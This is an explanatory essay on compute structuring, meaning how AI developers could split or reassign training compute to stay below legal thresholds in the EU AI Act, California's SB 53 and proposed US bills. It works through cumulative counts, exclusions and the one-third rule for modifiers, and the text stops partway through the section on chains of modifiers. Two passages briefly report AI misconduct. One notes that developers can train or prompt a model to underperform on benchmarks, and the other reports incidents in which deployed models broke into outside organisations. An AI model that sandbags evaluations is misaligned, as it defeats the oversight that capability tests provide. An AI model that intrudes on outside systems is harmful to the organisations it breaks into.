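# Splitting AI Training to Stay Below Compute Thresholds, and Whether a Tax on Chips Avoids the Problem

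## How compute thresholds and chip taxes measure AI training

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation, set in a law or bill, above which special duties apply to an AI model. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models. A developer who wants to avoid these duties can train a smaller model, or do just as much training but arrange it so that no counted part crosses the threshold. The second approach is called compute structuring, a name borrowed from banking, where some customers split a large cash deposit into small ones to stay under the amount that a bank must report.

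How far developers can avoid a compute threshold by splitting up their training depends on exactly what the authorities add up. A tax on every AI chip would apply however the chips' owners organise their training, but whether it avoids the problem depends on the same thing.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts its training text well. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as one multiplication or one addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured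 in FLOP per second, would then correspond to the car's speed.

Two estimates are standard. One starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut their training text. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. The model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's line. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For those, N is the number in use.)

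The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a developer runs 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. An H100's peak speed is roughly 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, C = 32,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, or almost exactly 10^26 FLOP. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the same chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about half the time. The American definitions count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

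A developer has all these inputs before training starts, but outsiders often do not. When inputs are missing, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. An error that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method inferred 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out.

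The word "training" is also used loosely. Most of the computation usually happens in pre-training, the long first run on a broad mass of text. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no agreed standard for what to count, and that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and all later training. The EU and California both count more than the final pre-training run, but they differ in what they include.

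### How large current models are

The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's website in September 2026. That is fifty times the EU's threshold and five times California's. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold.

Larger training runs than Grok 4's may exist, because many developers do not publish their figures and Grok 4 dates from July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, the largest runs of 2026 were above 10^27 FLOP, and the hardware for such runs exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre it knows of, which serves Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. By the hardware formula,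 again assuming 40% utilisation, the site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours, 10^26 in a little over four days and 2 × 10^27 in 90 days.

Not every leading model is on that scale, though. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even on that narrower reading, some models close to the frontier fall below California's threshold without any structuring. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5.

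The number of models above each compute threshold is growing. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

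### Why regulators count operations

Regulators count the arithmetic operations used in training because they want to find the models that might be dangerous before anyone has tested them, and compute is the best early sign they have. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters to match, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth, well-studied curve known as a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3's development, in which smaller versions scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If that is right, it is a reason to test every model above some size, since no one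 can predict which model will jump.

Compute also has practical advantages. It is quantifiable, developers can calculate it in advance, and using a lot of it is expensive, so the rules mostly don't affect universities and small firms. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's article for the law firm Fenwick, cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training a model would cost $7–10 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70–100 million at 10^26, in prices from around 2024.

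The standard objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that governments should look at what models can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, agrees that the proxy is crude but defends thresholds as a way to decide which models to test. Testing for dangerous abilities is slow and costly, so requiring it of every new model would hurt start-ups most. The article argues that the test results should then determine whether a developer may release the model. I see no obvious flaw in this argument for having a filter, but it doesn't establish where the threshold should be, and the right level changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25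 in two and a half years.

Transformer also discusses the worry that developers will stay below thresholds by using decentralised training, which is spread over many owners' machines. It argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to also lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of getting caught. This argument addresses concealment, but it is much weaker against open structuring, where the developer truthfully reports every part of the work and no part reaches the threshold.

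The consequences of crossing a compute threshold vary widely. Under the EU's Act, a developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives with a threshold of 10^26, would require developers to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks and to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents. Developers that spend more would also need outside audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying the order. Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a set amount of compute.

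### What a rule can attach to

The EU's Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all apply their thresholds to individual models, counting the total operations used to train each one. The FRONTIER Act's total explicitly includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The bill would let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, which is odd given how fast algorithms improve.

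Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a similar threshold, also at 10^26 operations. It also required owners to report any computing cluster that was in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. That peak is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, but owners had to report it whether or not anyone used it for training.

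The words "single data centre" matter most for splitting, because two neighbouring sites, each at 60% of the limit, would both have fallen outside the rule. Harned points out that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same speed and network figures without requiring a single data centre. A U.S. Senate bill from the same year went back to "physically co-located machines".

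The order also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. Under the order's initial definition, a model counted if it both took more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a reportable cluster. Such a rule relies on what each provider can see on its own machines.

A threshold can also be set in dollars instead of FLOP, as in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million "at the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States". Companies that offer such a system to others would have to keep the ability to shut it down, and the Department of Homeland Security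 could order them to shut it down in an emergency.

That definition uses a notional price, so a developer can't get below the threshold by owning its chips or finding cheap electricity abroad. But the amount of compute that a dollar threshold allows changes with the price of compute. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At half that price, it would buy twice as much. The bill also says "developed" where other rules say "trained". Read broadly, "developed" would include the experiments that precede a final run, which can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although its final run was smaller.

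The bill covers a technology only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, which narrows the bill considerably. Read literally, this test would exclude a model released this spring, because it had no revenue last year, unless officials treat successive versions as one technology, which they might. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill leaves the specific rules on coverage to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security.

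Neither House bill has become law. The Kill Switch bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress sits in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page lists cosponsors from both parties and no roll-call votes. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was also introduced on 23 July and went to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the laws it means. In November, Trahan released a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for it.

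The FRONTIER Act also sets thresholds in dollars, but they apply to the company rather than the model. Its heavier duties begin for developers that, together with their affiliates, have spent $1 billion or $10 billion, depending on the tier, on AI development over three years and have met a revenue test. Rearranging training runs within a corporate group doesn't change that total, but the tiers apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations.

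| What the rule attaches to | Example | What the authorities add up | Splitting it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | EU AI Act, SB 53, FRONTIER Act | Operations that went into one model | Building on another developer's model; training in stages, if the rule does not add the stages together |
| A cluster | Second test in Executive Order 14110 | Peak speed of the machines at one site | Spreading a run over several smaller sites |
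| A cloud customer | Reporting duty on cloud companies in Executive Order 14110 | One customer's use of one provider | Renting from several providers |
| The cost of a system's compute | AI Kill Switch Act | Market price of the compute behind one system | Building on another developer's model; stages, depending on how officials read "developed" |
| A developer's spending | Higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act | Three years of AI spending, affiliates included | Dividing the work among companies with no common owner |

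### A tax that counts chips

A chip tax would be an excise on AI accelerators, the specialised chips such as the H100 that do nearly all large-scale training. A company would pay it once per chip, when it makes, first sells or imports the chip. In the hardware formula, the tax depends on the number of chips, not on how they are used, and it has no threshold to stay below. This is the basis for the claim that developers cannot avoid it by splitting training. A developer who needs 32,000 chips pays the same tax whether it uses them for one run or ten, in one building or five. The drawback of this simplicity is that the tax does not identify which models to test. It makes all computing on such chips more expensive, including answering users' everyday questions.

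A developer can arrange the work in four ways that test both the thresholds and that claim: training one model in stages, building on an existing model, dividing the work among several cloud providers or sites, or moving it to another country.

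## Training one model in stages under the EU and California rules

Suppose one developer trains a language model in three stages: 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, 3 × 10^24 of further pre-training on newer, better-chosen text, and 2.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Each stage is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the total is 1.15 × 10^25. The EU and California both add such stages together, though they differ on what else they include.

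### How the EU adds up the stages

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes models that have them as models "with systemic risk", whose developers have testing, reporting and security duties. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the cumulative total includes all activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

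A developer could still argue that each stage produces a new model with its own compute count. Or it might release the model after the second stage, at 9 × 10^24 operations, and do the reinforcement learning later, since the recital mentions only compute used before deployment.

Both arguments fail under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the developer, or by someone it pays to work on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. Calling the first stage an experiment wouldn't help either, because a developer that starts a run from existing weights (the model's learned numbers) must count the compute used to produce them. The count restarts only when the developer starts a new model from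 scratch.

The Commission also expects the developer to estimate this total before the large pre-training run starts, since the developer has to reserve its chips by then anyway. If the plan includes all three stages, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass the threshold, which could be before it has trained anything. If the developer planned only two stages, it must keep a running total for as long as the model is in use, and the two weeks start when it knows that a further stage will take the total over the threshold. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can fine it and designate the model anyway, and the duties then apply from the moment the model qualified.

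The guidelines aren't binding. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. A challenge seems most plausible over training after release, where the recital's wording favours the developer.

The broad definition of a model incidentally helps some developers. Those that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this grace period to the model's entire lifecycle. Read literally, this means a developer can keep training an old model without complying until the deadline, but must comply immediately for any new model it releases.

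A developer slightly above the threshold can also openly seek to avoid the duties by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. But the Commission considers how far the total exceeds the threshold, and the largest known training run used fifty times the threshold. A developer at 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reasonable case, and making it may well cost less than rearranging the training.

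### Revisions and enforcement in 2026

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act seem to have left the compute threshold unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amending regulation, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but no change to the threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, describes the amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards.

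The guidelines also appear unchanged. In April 2026, the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented the July 2025 text as current. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the criteria it describes match the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had recommended a threshold of 10^26. They thought 10^25 would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At 10^26, the developer in the example could make every stage eight times larger and still stay below the threshold. The Commission can itself change the threshold through a delegated act.

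The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. More than thirty providers received the first requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish blog post.

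The Commission's tone has hardened since then. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned the two companies about incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The questions reported so far concern security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, copyright and transparency. None of this coverage mentions a dispute over how a developer added up its compute, so the difficult cases under the cumulative rule remain open, even though the rule is enforceable.

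### What the EU count leaves out

A developer that can't separate its stages may still be able to exclude some computation from the total. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions. In the example, the developer would have to exclude 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% of the total, to reach the threshold.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, offers the clearest opportunity to stay below the threshold. If the data is private, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer counts none of this compute, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other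 public text. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

Publishing the data could substantially reduce the compute that counts. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25% of its pre-training compute, which it calls a relatively extreme case. If the same share of the first stage in the example went on generating data, publishing that data would remove 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP from the total. That would leave exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies only above that. However, competitors would also get the data.

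Erben and colleagues would have left most synthetic data out of the count, whether public or private. They argue that it keeps its value for training other models, much like text written by people, and that the compute needed to generate it varies enormously with how strictly a developer filters it. These are reasonable points, but recital 111 explicitly includes synthetic data generation. Leaving out private data would also give developers a much easier way to stay below the threshold than they have now, since they wouldn't have to make the data public.

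Another exception covers the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The compute used to run them presumably counts, since it isn't on the list of exceptions. Epoch AI considers this exception a serious gap, because the quality of the scores largely determines what the main model learns, and a laboratory may generate millions of answers to build a good reward model. It gives no typical figure for the compute involved. For this exception alone to bring the example down to the threshold, training the reward model would have to take 60% of the reinforcement learning compute, which seems a lot.

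The main model's own practice attempts can use far more compute than the learning that follows. Erben and colleagues show this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Counting only the compute that directly updates the model would therefore miss almost all of the total. The Commission uses this narrower count to decide whether a smaller model is general-purpose, but it uses the broader total for the 10^25 threshold.

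Failed experiments don't count if all they contributed was lessons for the staff. This exclusion could cover a lot of compute, but none in the example, where every stage shaped the final weights. The boundary is awkward for synthetic data, because discarded samples count but a failed experiment in generating data does not. Suppose a developer generates five private data sets, at 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, and trains on the best one. All 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP count if the other four are discarded samples, but only 5 × 10^23 if they are failed experiments. The guidelines have no test to tell them apart, and the difference of 2 × 10^24 is more than the developer in the example would need.

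The largest allowance is the margin of error for estimates, rather than an exclusion. Developers may estimate their compute by any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. A report of 9 × 10^24 is therefore acceptable for a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25, and the total in the example falls within that range. A report just below 10^25 could be acceptable for a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25.

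The margin doesn't entitle developers to subtract 30% from a number they know. They must document their method and assumptions, and a developer that logged 1.15 × 10^25 could hardly defend 9 × 10^24 as its best judgement. The freedom to choose a method matters more. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on hardware and the other on the model's parameters, and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended requiring developers to report both estimates and using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the Commission's approach, the developer may report the lower estimate if it honestly believes that estimate is within the margin.

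| Compute | In the EU total? | What it could take out of the example's 1.15 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, discarded samples included | Yes | Nothing |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | 1.5 × 10^24, if this was a quarter of the first stage |
| Training reward models | No | Unknown |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No | Nothing |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Nothing |
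| Error in the estimate | Up to 30% of the reported figure | Up to about 2.7 × 10^24 |

The Commission also includes the compute behind merged weights and leaves out the training of a parent model used for distillation.

If the developer published its synthetic data and used the whole error margin, it could scale up all three stages by almost 30%, to about 1.5 × 10^25 in total, and still report a figure below the threshold. Reward models might add to this. The exclusions therefore matter to developers already close to 10^25, but they would not bring a model as large as Grok 4 below the threshold.

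### California's clause

SB 53 addresses staged training in the statute itself. According to the copy on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a foundation model above the 10^26 threshold is a "frontier model", and the total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". If each stage in the example were ten times larger, the total would be 1.15 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model.

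The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and it also counts compute that the developer "intends to use". A developer that plans all three stages from the start is therefore covered when it begins the first, while one that decides on the last stage only later is covered once it makes that decision.

California's definition is much shorter than the Commission's guidelines and leaves more open to dispute. It has no error margin and doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models, failed experiments or work that others do on a developer's behalf. A developer could argue that generating data is neither part of the "original training run" nor a modification of a model, and so doesn't count even if the data stays private. The state could reply that the law lists what the total "shall include" but doesn't limit it to those items. If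 the developer won, a company that spent a quarter of its pre-training compute on synthetic data would get the same reduction as in the EU without having to publish anything.

### The shift from pre-training to post-training

Adding up the stages matters more than it used to. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, so a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed very little. Post-training, everything after pre-training, then grew quickly because of reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI found that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't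 continue once reasoning training takes up most of the compute budget, but a count of pre-training alone would soon have become misleading.

Post-training took about 20% of the total training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, according to Erben and colleagues. They say they wouldn't have predicted this a year earlier. The reinforcement learning stage that takes the example model over the threshold is therefore realistic at 22% of the total.

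The same shift helps explain why a leading model can be smaller than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is rough because OpenAI hasn't published a figure. If it is right, GPT-5 was one of the most capable models at the time but was a third below California's threshold, though far above the EU's.

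There is no evidence that OpenAI kept GPT-5 small to avoid a rule. OpenAI released the model after Executive Order 14110 was revoked and before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so no American law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was in force. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep it small, because extra post-training was improving models more per FLOP than extra pre-training. A total below a threshold is therefore weak evidence of compute structuring, and regulators who treated it as proof would accuse efficient developers of evasion.

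### Unequal FLOP and designation by capability

If a FLOP of reasoning training improves a model more than a FLOP of pre-training, total FLOP is a poor measure of what the model can do. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it thinks OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

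Some of that improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answers, which uses compute after training that neither the EU nor California counts toward its total. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because its scores come from a single training run. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

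A developer near a threshold can therefore legally improve its model without raising its total compute, even if the rules add up every stage. It can keep the total at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, up to the point where the smaller base model starts to limit performance. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute will encourage designs that comply on paper while defeating the definition's purpose. Weighting each stage by its effect would address this, but Epoch AI points out that no one understands these effects, or how the stages interact, well enough to set the weights.

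The EU rules address this by letting the Commission designate a model as one with systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must find the model as capable as the leading ones or comparable to them in impact, and it can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Replying to critics of compute thresholds, Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, or be lowered every time algorithms improve, because designation can catch the smaller models that matter.

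The Commission would still need a way to decide which models are equivalent. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the same Joint Research Centre series, proposes combining scores on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MATH, into one measure of general ability. The Commission would then choose a reference model, and any model that scored above it would qualify. Leading models now get nearly everything right on several of these benchmarks, so the measure would need harder ones. Erben and colleagues also note that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform on a benchmark.

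Designation is also slower than the compute rule. A developer above the 10^25 threshold may have to notify the Commission before training starts, while a designated developer's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months. A developer that stays below the threshold could therefore sell a very capable model for some time before those duties apply, but it couldn't rely on staying below the threshold to avoid them permanently.

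California's definition of a frontier model has no such provision for models below its compute threshold, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, whatever it can do.

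## Building on another developer's model

Adding up the stages is simple when one developer runs them all. Suppose instead that firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated firm B trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The finished model took a total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the same as the three-stage model above. Whether anyone has safety duties for it depends on whose compute the authorities count.

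### How reuse saves compute

A developer that builds on another developer's model saves compute because it doesn't have to repeat the other's work. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists several techniques that improve a model for relatively little training compute, and proposes a legal remedy for each.

The most common technique is fine-tuning. A's weights already hold what the model learned from A's data, so B needs compute only for the training it adds. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos think it rarely changes a model's general abilities. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning, they use a scaling law in which prediction error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. They treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliable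 improvement. Solving (1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98 gives x = 0.144, or 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. They propose counting fine-tuning toward a threshold only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute in total, whether in one run or several.

This scaling law describes pre-training, but reinforcement learning can achieve far more per FLOP. Reasoning training like o1's probably takes less than 10% of the original compute, so it would stay below the 15% line. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute.

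Distillation trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher's answers are more informative than ordinary text, so the student needs less training to reach a given level. Pistillo and Villalobos say this can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten, but several of their examples compare a student with its own teacher. In one, Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. If the student is weaker than the teacher, that comparison overstates the saving. A fairer comparison is with an equally good model trained without a teacher, for which their chart shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. They also cite studies of reinforcement learning in which a trained agent helped to train a new one. The new agent needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old one, but only two to five times less to surpass it.

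Weight merging averages the parameters of two or more models, usually versions of the same base model that different people have fine-tuned. If one version is good at programming and another at law, the merged model can keep much of both skills. Merging takes very little compute. Averaging two models with a trillion parameters each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, roughly what such a model needs to produce a single token if it uses all its parameters.

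In model expansion, B copies a small model's parameters into part of a larger model and then trains the larger one. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found savings of 20–76%, but mostly on models such as BERT and GPT-2 that are tiny by current standards, so I would be cautious about applying those percentages to a model trained with around 10^25 FLOP.

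B can also leave the weights unchanged and let the model work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. The extra compute doesn't count as training compute, but B pays for it every time someone uses the model, so this is an expensive way to avoid a rule.

### The EU's one-third rule

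The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", but it doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes one. The European Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third more compute would reduce prediction error by about 4% under the scaling law above.

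B added 2.5 × 10^24, less than a third of A's 9 × 10^24, so the Commission wouldn't normally treat B as a provider. B's training doesn't count toward A's total either, because that includes only training by A or on its behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the one-third test is for downstream companies only, so A couldn't use it for its own later training. Two independent firms can therefore openly produce a model without either having the systemic-risk duties that a single developer would have. A still has a provider's ordinary duties for the model it published, such as having a copyright policy.

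If B adds 4 × 10^24 instead, it passes the test and becomes a provider. It must then count the compute used to train the weights it started from, so its total is 1.3 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. B therefore goes from having no total to report just below the one-third line to having a total of 1.2 × 10^25 just above it, although three-quarters of that is A's compute.

The Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. But this means a firm that modified a model as large as Grok 4 could add about 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP, more than California's entire threshold, without exceeding the one-third limit. The original developer would at least have assessed the base model's risks. The Commission thinks a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications that use more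 than a third of the original compute will affect those risks, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That seems doubtful for reinforcement learning, given how much DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

The guidelines may also undercount reinforcement learning. For models without systemic risk, they define training compute as the compute that directly updates the parameters. If that definition applies to the one-third test, the compute B uses to generate practice attempts doesn't count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If B's 4 × 10^24 were all reinforcement learning, and B learned once from every attempt, only three-quarters of it, or 3 × 10^24, would count. That is exactly a third of A's compute, and the test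 requires more. The Commission could reply that the broader count applies when it decides whether a model has systemic risk.

Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, notes that the guidelines acknowledge B may not know how much compute A used. If B can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets B's allowance at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. A's model doesn't, so B's allowance would fall from 3 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^22, about a ninetieth as much, and B would become a provider even in the first version of the example. B therefore has good reason to estimate A's compute.

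All of these figures are indicative, and the question is still whether the model changed significantly. The Commission could treat B as a provider even below the one-third threshold if B had turned an ordinary model into a leading one. It could also designate the model as one with systemic risk. But a modifier that relies on the published test has a strong argument that it acted in good faith.

### Chains of modifiers

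The guidelines don't specify which model counts as the "original" if firm C then modifies B's model. If it is always A's, each newcomer can add up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25, 1.5 × 10^25, 1.8 × 10^25 and so on. If it is the model the newcomer started from, each can add up to a third of the total so far. The total then grows by a factor of 4/3 each time and reaches ten times A's original figure after eight modifications. In both cases, no firm in the chain exceeds the one-third threshold.

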